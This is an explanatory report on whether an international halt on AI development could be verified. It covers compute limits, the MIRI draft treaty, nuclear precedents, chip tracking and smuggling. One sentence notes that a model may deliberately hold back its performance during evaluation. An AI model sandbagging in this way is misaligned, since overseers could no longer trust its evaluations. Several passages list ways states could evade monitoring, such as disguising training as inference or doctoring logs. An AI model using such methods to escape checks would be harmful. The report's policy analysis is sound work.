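# Can an international halt on AI development be verified?

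## What a halt is and what would have to be checked

An international halt on AI development is an agreement between states to stop AI training, research or deployment that they judge dangerous. It may leave existing AI services running. Its advocates mainly want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) from being built before anyone knows how to control it. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted several. Under all of them, a state that stops while its rival continues in secret may lose badly, so each state wants proof that the others have stopped too. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for the two countries only if each has enough confidence in the other's restraint.

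In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expect that under a pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must cover every country. The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that favours a halt.

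Verification is any process that gives one party better grounds to believe that another is keeping an agreement, usually by detecting violations. Enforcement is what the parties do about a known violation. If a state expels its inspectors and openly resumes training, the violation is already known and the remaining problem is enforcement. Scher and colleagues design their detection methods for covert violations, and for overt ones they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Willingness to sign is a separate matter, and they concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Governments will hesitate to sign an agreement they cannot check, and enforcement cannot help if a violation is discovered too late. A verification system therefore has to detect violations in less than the "breakout time", the interval between a group's first attempt to build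 a superintelligence and its success.

Events in 2026 made the question practical. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that says the world lacks tools for slowing automated AI development and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The same month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein AI in, as Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November the UK proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office outlined in *We need to draw a line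 in the sand* (2026). The compact covers human control, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but contains no halt and no limit on computing power.

### Why most proposals count chips

Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Developers usually train in stages, with a long first run on a very large body of data (pre-training) followed by further runs that refine the result (post-training). Most halt proposals would stop developers from making more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. The same chips can do both training and inference, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying a halt.

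The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The capacity of a group of chips is the number of operations it can perform each second, and proposals usually state it in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. Dividing the size of a run by the capacity of a cluster gives the time the run would take. Sixteen H100s working at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²² FLOP would take them about 7.3 days. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters therefore also limits unmonitored training, provided that nobody can run a cluster for years or join several together.

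Regulators would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the available proxy is computing power. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to track than code or algorithms, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this requires. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories produce all the key processors, though he adds that the number is hard to test. China's own supply chain is growing, which makes production somewhat less concentrated.

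Large numbers of chips also draw a lot of power. According to Scher, one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized or large town. The argument is weaker for small numbers of chips, because sixteen H100s draw only about as much as a street of houses.

### What governments would have to be able to do

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, a government that wanted to stop dangerous AI work would need to be able to restrict training, inference and post-training. Which of these matters most depends on how late the halt comes. If no dangerous model exists yet, restricting training may be enough. Once one exists, anyone with a copy can run or refine it, so authorities also have to control inference and post-training.

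Barnett and colleagues list measures in six groups and rate the technological readiness of each measure. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means not even working prototypes exist. The table gives examples from each group. Its last column follows from how the measures work.

| Group | Examples, with readiness | What the group restricts |
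|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments (high); periodic inspections (high); chips that report their own location (low) | Nothing by itself, but limits on training, post-training and inference all depend on it |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories (high); verified factory shutdowns (high); checking that new chips contain control features (low) | All three activities, by limiting the supply of chips |
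| Compute monitoring | Thresholds for training runs (high); controls at data centres (high); chips built only for inference (medium); monitoring by software (low) | Training and post-training, and inference where monitors can tell what a workload is |
| Non-compute monitoring | Outside evaluation of models (high); whistleblower channels (high); auditors inside companies (medium) | Concealment: it reveals which models exist and what they can do |
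| Limiting proliferation | Limits on releasing models openly (high); security for model files (medium); models that resist further training (low) | Inference and post-training by outsiders |
| Research | Tracking key researchers (high); bans on specific lines of research (medium) | Better algorithms, which lower the amount of computing power a given ability requires |

Barnett and colleagues compare five plans for a halt, which differ a good deal in how much checking they require. A moratorium on chip production requires the least, since rival states need only confirm that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips. Chips already in use would keep running, however, so the moratorium's value depends on how early it starts. Another plan, called "Last-minute Wake-up", begins after AI has already caused substantial harm. It needs worldwide monitoring of computing power, perhaps of inference too,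 along with research bans and tight security around the most capable models. All five plans require substantial control over AI chips, and most depend on at least some measures rated low in readiness. The ratings are preliminary estimates from mid-2025.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's. Scher and colleagues published its full text in 2025 under the same title, with fifteen articles and a commentary. The agreement would begin between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the monitoring, and each of the two founding countries could veto its decisions.

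Article I prohibits the development of superintelligence by any means. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so later articles ban the steps that lead towards it and define the most important ones in FLOP. The draft defines training as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A separate, lower limit for post-training applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

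| Training run | Rule | Time for 16 H100s to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight | n/a |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | About 10 weeks |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | 2 years |

The top limit is strict by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of those models' developers have let anyone download them, so the draft leaves people free to run such models and aims only to prevent large modifications.

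The rule for chips would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together on a job. A second limit, on total chip memory, is meant to hinder distributed training, in which several sites share one training run. States would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate their clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards and halt production wherever tracking is impossible.

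Under a halt, companies could still keep their data centres and run existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, as long as monitors could confirm that the chips were doing nothing else. If they could not confirm this, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Factories could continue making AI chips under supervision. The agency could approve exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

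Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they have already changed the chip limit. An earlier version of the treaty, which Scher presented in August 2025, set it at 8 H100s, and the commentary on the later text says it may have to return to that level. A likely reason is that 16 unmonitored chips could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. The same chips would need two years to reach the general ban, which is slow enough to deter most people, so the rule on modifying existing models is easier to break with a cluster that nobody has to declare.

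Limits on computing power would also become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen chips could then train it in about a week. Single inventions can bring larger drops. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the requirement roughly sevenfold. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better AI chips, new ways of making them, and training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted.

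### Three things to find out

Whether a state is keeping such an agreement comes down to three questions of fact, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Inspectors would have to check for hidden chips, because monitoring declared data centres is of little use if a state also has undeclared ones. They would have to account for both the chips that existed before the agreement and those that factories have made since. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a small hidden share of a very large stock could still be enough for a prohibited training run.

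When inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work without learning the owner's commercial or military secrets. The draft concentrates on separating training from inference, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research themselves. But *Pacing the Frontier*, published eleven months later, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, some inference is dangerous too, and inspectors would need to know what a model is working on as well as whether it is running. Scher and colleagues consider that a much harder task, and warn that it may become impossible if capabilities advance far enough before a halt begins.

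Verifiers would have to check whether banned research is going on. A determined intelligence service would probably notice large projects, because they need many specialists and chips. A few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would leave far less evidence. In his talk, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because checking it internationally "looks pretty hard".

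## The case that a halt can be verified

Researchers who think states could verify a halt usually start from nuclear arms control. Rival states have checked one another's nuclear programmes for more than fifty years, and much of the work has been counting missiles, weighing containers and watching gates. Inspectors could count and guard AI chips in much the same way. Observing what a chip is computing is harder, and most of the proposed new technology deals with that problem.

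### The nuclear record

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how states checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement and how often the checks failed.

Under non-proliferation treaties, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. They declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check these declarations against the material. The inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stock. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion.

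The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) also agreed to limit their missiles and bombers. At first they relied on satellites, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Later treaties, beginning with one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, added exchanges of data on the number, type and location of weapons, and quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year. Foreign monitors lived beside three missile plants and, without entering them, examined outgoing objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design.

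Bans on nuclear tests rely mainly on remote sensors. A network of about 300 stations picks up the acoustic waves and airborne particles that an explosion produces, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each kind. Researchers know of only a few attempts at serious violations under these systems, and the checks detected all of them. With so few attempts, it is hard to say whether the systems deterred cheating or few states wanted to cheat. The strongest form of IAEA inspection dates only from the late 1990s, and Baker counts only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapon while subject to it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there.

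Until the 1990s, the IAEA used a weaker inspection system that concentrated on the sites states had declared. The agency missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, in some cases for years. Iraq came close to building a weapon, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and its programme was discovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators of the original system had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret site, and had thought wide-ranging inspections politically unacceptable. After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors follow up tips and take samples almost anywhere in a country. An AI treaty therefore needs to include powers to investigate undeclared sites from the beginning.

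Baker's optimism about verifying limits on AI depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips securely and affordably without exposing the owner's secrets. States would also have to set up a first, incomplete verification system with flexible legal powers, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, then covered all declared facilities, and only later looked for hidden ones. Baker argues that, with both preparations made, the foreseeable problems of secrecy, cost and missing legal precedent would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. But Baker calls the preparations "tall orders", and the argument covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, so it gives much less support to a limit as low as the 16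 chips in MIRI's draft agreement.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, described what such a system might contain. They assumed that a state with physical access to the chips would be willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They also assumed that governments would be as committed to cooperation as the United States was to its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They considered three goals, the first of which was to locate the chips.

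Inspectors could start with existing methods. Each state would declare its AI data centres and list every chip in a register, and inspectors would visit to check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against it. If operators might move chips between visits, cameras and guards at the exits would monitor the site. Gathering the chips into fewer buildings would make these checks easier, and companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

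Inspectors can detect a large theft of chips by checking a small random sample, but detecting a small theft takes a much larger sample. Suppose a data centre should hold 100,000 chips. If 1,000 are missing, inspectors who look for 230 randomly chosen chips have a 90% chance of noticing. If only 20 are missing, just enough for a cluster above MIRI's limit, they would have to look for almost 11,000 for the same chance. Cameras and exit checks therefore matter more as the limit gets lower.

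The high-tech alternative is a chip that proves its own location. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than this limit. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in a different machine. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined state. They expect a secure version to take at least two years, and replacing most existing chips would take more than another year.

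Proponents of verification would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Satellites can show a large building under construction but are unlikely to show whether it holds AI chips. A search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but a state could probably hide a site well below that size. New chips come from fewer than 20 factories, which inspectors could watch. The millions of chips already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of them. Governments would have to reconstruct one from sales records, declarations, intelligence and informers.

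### Checking what known chips are doing

The second goal is to show that chips in known locations are not being used in a large training run. The simplest way is to switch them off, since inspectors can confirm from power supplies or thermal images that a data centre is idle. A halt that leaves existing services running needs more selective methods, and Scher and Thiergart describe several that inspectors could combine.

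The operator could keep accounts in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Inspectors would verify as many of the declared jobs as they can and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 8-bit precision and half the theoretical speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 96% of the month's total. For the draft's lower limit on post-training, the figure rises to about 99.6%. The accounts would have to be stricter still if a violator could spread the work over several months.

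Such precision is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A job that the operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the difference is five times the draft's ceiling. An operator could also falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the chip time for something else.

Inspectors could check that a declared job took place by re-running part of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data, settings and random numbers used. Inspectors choose a stretch between two copies, load the first, repeat the calculations and check whether the result matches the second. Since they repeat only samples, they need far less computing power than the original run. They would do this in a data centre that both sides trust and that would report only whether the results matched. Building one is a large task because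 each side would have to believe that the other could not use it to steal the model.

Bandwidth limits require no access to code. Inspectors divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Large training runs usually spread the data over many groups, which must keep exchanging gradients (the corrections that training makes to the model's parameters). For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of gradients at 16-bit precision is 140 gigabytes. A written answer to a user takes a few kilobytes, so a slow connection allows text services but seriously hinders training. Inspectors could enforce the limit with ordinary network equipment and cameras.

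Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options for a treaty needed soon. However, better methods of distributed training would weaken it, and the limit might block services that produce images or video. It also suits a higher threshold than MIRI's, because a single group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without an outside connection.

Power use is further evidence of what a chip is doing. Inspectors could record its power draw while confirming from the code that the work is permitted, then leave and compare later readings with that baseline. Without the baseline, an operator willing to accept a slowdown of around 20% could probably disguise training as inference.

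The most ambitious proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is to place a small secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or encrypt the chip's connections so that it can communicate only with approved chips. An international authority could remotely update the rules the processor enforces. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, which would be faster than designing new ones, but each side would still have to make sure that the other had not built in a secret way around the controls.

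### Confirming which model is running

The third goal is to confirm that the model a company uses is the one inspectors evaluated. Under a halt, a company might show inspectors an approved model and run a stronger one for its own use. A computer can reduce a model's files and code to a short fingerprint called a hash, which changes if anyone alters them. A protected area of the chip calculates the hash during the evaluation and again during normal operation, and signs both results. If the hashes match, the same model ran both times. Inspectors can check this without seeing the model's contents.

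The principle is largely settled, but in 2024 the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not built it to withstand advanced physical attacks. A match also doesn't show whether the evaluation was good. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and the developer or the model itself may deliberately hold back its performance.

None of these methods would reveal a few people working on a banned research idea. Scher and Thiergart propose detecting such work through the people involved. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills for advanced AI development or chip-making, few enough for governments to keep track of. Inspectors could interview them in neutral places, and states could offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation.

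### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each method and roughly estimated how long it would take to develop. The table shows a selection of the methods, with the access each requires.

| Method | Development time | Feasibility | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, inspections and cameras | Under 1 year | High | Entry to data centres |
| Location by signal delay | 2–4 years | High | Network connection to the chip |
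| Switching off data centres | Under 1 year | High | Power readings or thermal images |
| Accounts of chip-hours | Under 1 year | Medium | Records of jobs |
| Re-running sampled work | 1–5 years | Medium | Full training records, in a trusted data centre |
| Bandwidth limits | Under 1 year | High | Buildings and network equipment |
| Power readings with a baseline | Under 2 years | High | Temporary access to code |
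| FlexHEG processors | 2–5 years | Medium | Chips, long enough to fit the device |
| Matching the hash of a model | 1–4 years | Medium | Signed hashes |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | High | Staff |

Scher and Thiergart's central claim is that physical access can often make up for immature technology. A camera in the data centre can replace a chip that reports its own location, and an inspector who reads the code can do much of what a FlexHEG would do. They conclude that verification of many AI agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided that governments want it badly enough. The claim is convincing for counting and guarding chips, where inspectors learn little about the owner's work. It is weaker for checking workloads, because inspectors would need to see the code and the model, which a state most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart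 compare the sensitivity of this information to that of the location of nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors might live on site with limited contact with their home countries, but accepting this arrangement would take a great deal of trust.

They also admit that the "vast majority" of the approaches they examined need years of development before anyone can use them. If a national government made the work a priority, they think it could have minimal versions within months and robust ones within a few years. Waiting for a disaster before starting might leave too little time. They don't expect the methods to work against a state helped by a superintelligent AI, so the system would have to be in place before such an AI exists.

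### Combining imperfect methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the cooperation each one needs. A state can use the first group, national technical means, without the other side's consent. Access-dependent methods require permission to visit, and hardware-dependent methods require agreement on how manufacturers build chips.

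| Heading | Methods | Possible evasions |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites cooled by a lake, small secretive teams, data centres inside power plants, older or home-made chips, shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hidden equipment, doctored logs, concealed code, work at unregistered organisations |
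| Hardware-dependent | Location tracking, automatic reports of prohibited use | False locations, altered chip software, distributed training |

Infrared satellite images can show the heat that chips give off. Analysts can roughly estimate a site's FLOP from its electricity use, though probably only well enough to catch large violations. Customs records might show a region importing far more chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could flag unusual purchases. The closest precedent for automatic reporting is a line of Nvidia graphics cards whose built-in software detected when owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

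Wasil and colleagues accept that someone could evade any one method, but argue that the strengths of one would cover the weaknesses of another. A state that hides a data centre underground still has to buy the chips and keep the staff quiet. Combining methods protects less if one choice defeats several of them. For example, a small site with older chips and a few loyal employees would give off little heat, use little electricity and leave few traces in customs records.

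Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developed the idea of overlapping protection in more detail. They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
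- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, to check that the declared jobs add up to the total
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three layers are close to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that can choose loyal staff and silence the others. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their analysis covers thousands of chips running for several months, so its reassuring conclusions do not apply to clusters of a few dozen chips.

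In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They are more cautious than Scher and Thiergart, although Scher is also a co-author of this report. Their main scheme combines simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres with one jointly verified data centre that analyses the results confidentially. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even with five more years. In a later Lawfare article, *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) again argued that new tools could make agreements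 credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

A joint US-Chinese paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), followed on 24 November 2026. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the two countries could check, and distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could develop the technology in a way that both trust. A monitoring device is of little use if one side suspects the other of having tampered with its design. The paper does not present the methods as ready for a treaty. Some are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of officials and companies.

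## The case that it cannot be verified, and the replies

Critics of a verified halt make three claims that are easy to confuse: that a state could cheat without anyone noticing, that governments would never accept the necessary checks, and that the checks would cost more than they are worth. Better technology can help answer the first claim but does much less to answer the other two, since even a perfect sensor is useless if governments refuse to admit inspectors.

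### States that would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They say American law would make American firms obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms did not. China is also behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, they add, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They want the United States to keep its lead by denying China chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

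As historical evidence, they cite Germany, which broke the limits that the Treaty of Versailles set on its forces while the other parties knew and did nothing. They also cite what they consider the extremely poor record of the Soviet Union and then Russia in keeping arms treaties. The German case was a failure of enforcement, since the violations were detected. Baker judged the Soviet and Russian record less harshly. Under the three US-Russian treaties with extensive inspections, the United States mostly confirmed that the other side was complying. It alleged serious secret cheating once, over a banned missile, and then left that treaty. The two countries accused each other more often under treaties with weaker checks.

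MIRI has answered the charge that China would sign an agreement and then start a secret project. It suggests supplementing chip monitoring with foreign auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. OpenAI, for example, might only build products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors permanently on the premises. A precedent is the two government inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. This arrangement would remove part of the imbalance that worries Dodge and Hochberg, because both countries would face the same inspectors as well as their own courts.

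MIRI expects some chips to escape monitoring, and guesses the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. A state might hide chips before the agreement starts, or someone might buy up gaming processors and modify them. The number should fall as chips wear out, though MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly that would happen. It thinks the total would probably be too small to be a major concern, but admits that this is hard to predict.

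Even the lowest guess is large compared with the draft's limits. At 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's ceiling, in about 28 hours. In a year they could do roughly a hundred times the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's optimism therefore depends heavily on informers or intelligence agencies noticing a violator gathering the chips and staffing the project, and on the fear of punishment.

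A long halt would also leave the authorities unsure what a hidden project could have achieved. MIRI considers letting them run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a violator might have. It has mixed feelings about the idea because the authorities would be doing the research the treaty is meant to prevent.

MIRI's reply works better against the claim that cheating would go unnoticed than against the claim that states would never agree, because it assumes leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Such leaders would spend billions on better checks and threaten to destroy the data centres of any state that refused them, which MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint". Dodge and Hochberg instead expect leaders to see advanced AI mainly as a source of national power and to undermine any rule that keeps them from it. Inspection methods cannot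 determine which of these beliefs governments will hold.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Baker lists several differences between nuclear and AI verification. Inspectors can find traces of uranium enrichment because centrifuges scatter unusual particles, but training a model leaves nothing comparable in the air. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a computer was doing from limited access to its code. States negotiated nuclear treaties after clear demonstrations of the danger, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote in 2023. AI is easier to control in one respect, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply or process uranium.

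Dodge and Hochberg go further and call AI arms control a category error. Inspectors can count missiles under a treaty, they argue, but AI is a general-purpose technology with great commercial value. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from a conversation with one of the authors.) They also cite Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared nuclear technology for civilian use. Some of the material and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

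Models are also easier to copy than bombs. DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025. Within weeks Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei were offering it, so governments could not recall every copy, even under a treaty.

Advocates of a halt reply that they want to stop the next models, which will need many chips no matter how many copies of the old ones exist. The example of the legal brief counts against a treaty that regulates how people use a model, but verifying a halt on training only requires telling training apart from inference. The commercial value of chips may even help, because, as MIRI points out, owners could still earn money from monitored chips, which would leave fewer idle ones for criminals to buy.

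This is a good reply for new models, but it leaves the existing ones in use. Dodge and Hochberg note that in April 2026 an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, found thousands of unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. A halt on training would not stop the use of such a model if it had already spread.

The reply also gets weaker as AI systems take over AI research, because the example of the legal brief then applies to a halt too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

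### Smuggled chips

Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot check or cap computing power, yet the export controls they prefer also depend on knowing where chips go. They concede that some chips get past the present controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still brought in large numbers of them.

The best recent estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The research group first added up the chips that had left legal channels, according to indictments and news reports. The total came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, mostly from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported tens of thousands more chips than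 its data centres seemed to contain.

Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. As a cross-check, it estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the amount each one sold. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and many of the allegations have not reached a verdict. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported further evidence: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

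These figures show how badly one country's export rules can work when the destination country does not want to enforce them. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Under a halt, China would have promised to declare every chip, including smuggled ones, and its police would have a reason to look for them. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, the smuggled chips would be the easiest to leave out of its declaration, because American sales records place them in other countries. Epoch AI's middle estimate for China alone is higher than MIRI's highest guess for all the chips that would escape monitoring, so MIRI's guess is plausible only if inspectors could find many chips that American investigators have missed.

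### Location checks and back doors

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to reduce smuggling, would make exporters equip advanced chips with some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and a choice of methods, including location signals from the chip and "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

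The act was close to passing in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet voted on it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders were about to release the text.

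Nvidia has said little in public about whether the checks would work. Its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters who asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). In December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

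A chip that reports its location might also report other things, or let someone other than its owner control it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the features the act would require could open the systems that use the chips to attack. China's internet regulator raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

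The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location software would require little change. It also says the method would not let governments spy on users. These are reasonable answers to an American manufacturer, but they would not reassure a Chinese official who distrusts American software. The act would also cover only exported chips, not those in American data centres or those China makes for itself. States that rejected chips with location software for fear of back doors could still rely on cameras and visiting inspectors, but they would have to let more foreigners into their data centres.

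### The price of inspection

Baker roughly estimated what it would cost to inspect large AI data centres, using the IAEA for comparison. The agency applies safeguards at about 700 nuclear facilities, and a full stocktaking at a large one can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks.

| Measure | Nuclear safeguards | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the work | About 2,900 inspections a year | 100–1,000 large data centres, fewer of them with advanced AI chips |
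| Items examined each year | About 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items | 58,000–580,000 chips |
| Output lost to interruptions | About 0.002% of the world economy | About 0.006% of the world economy |

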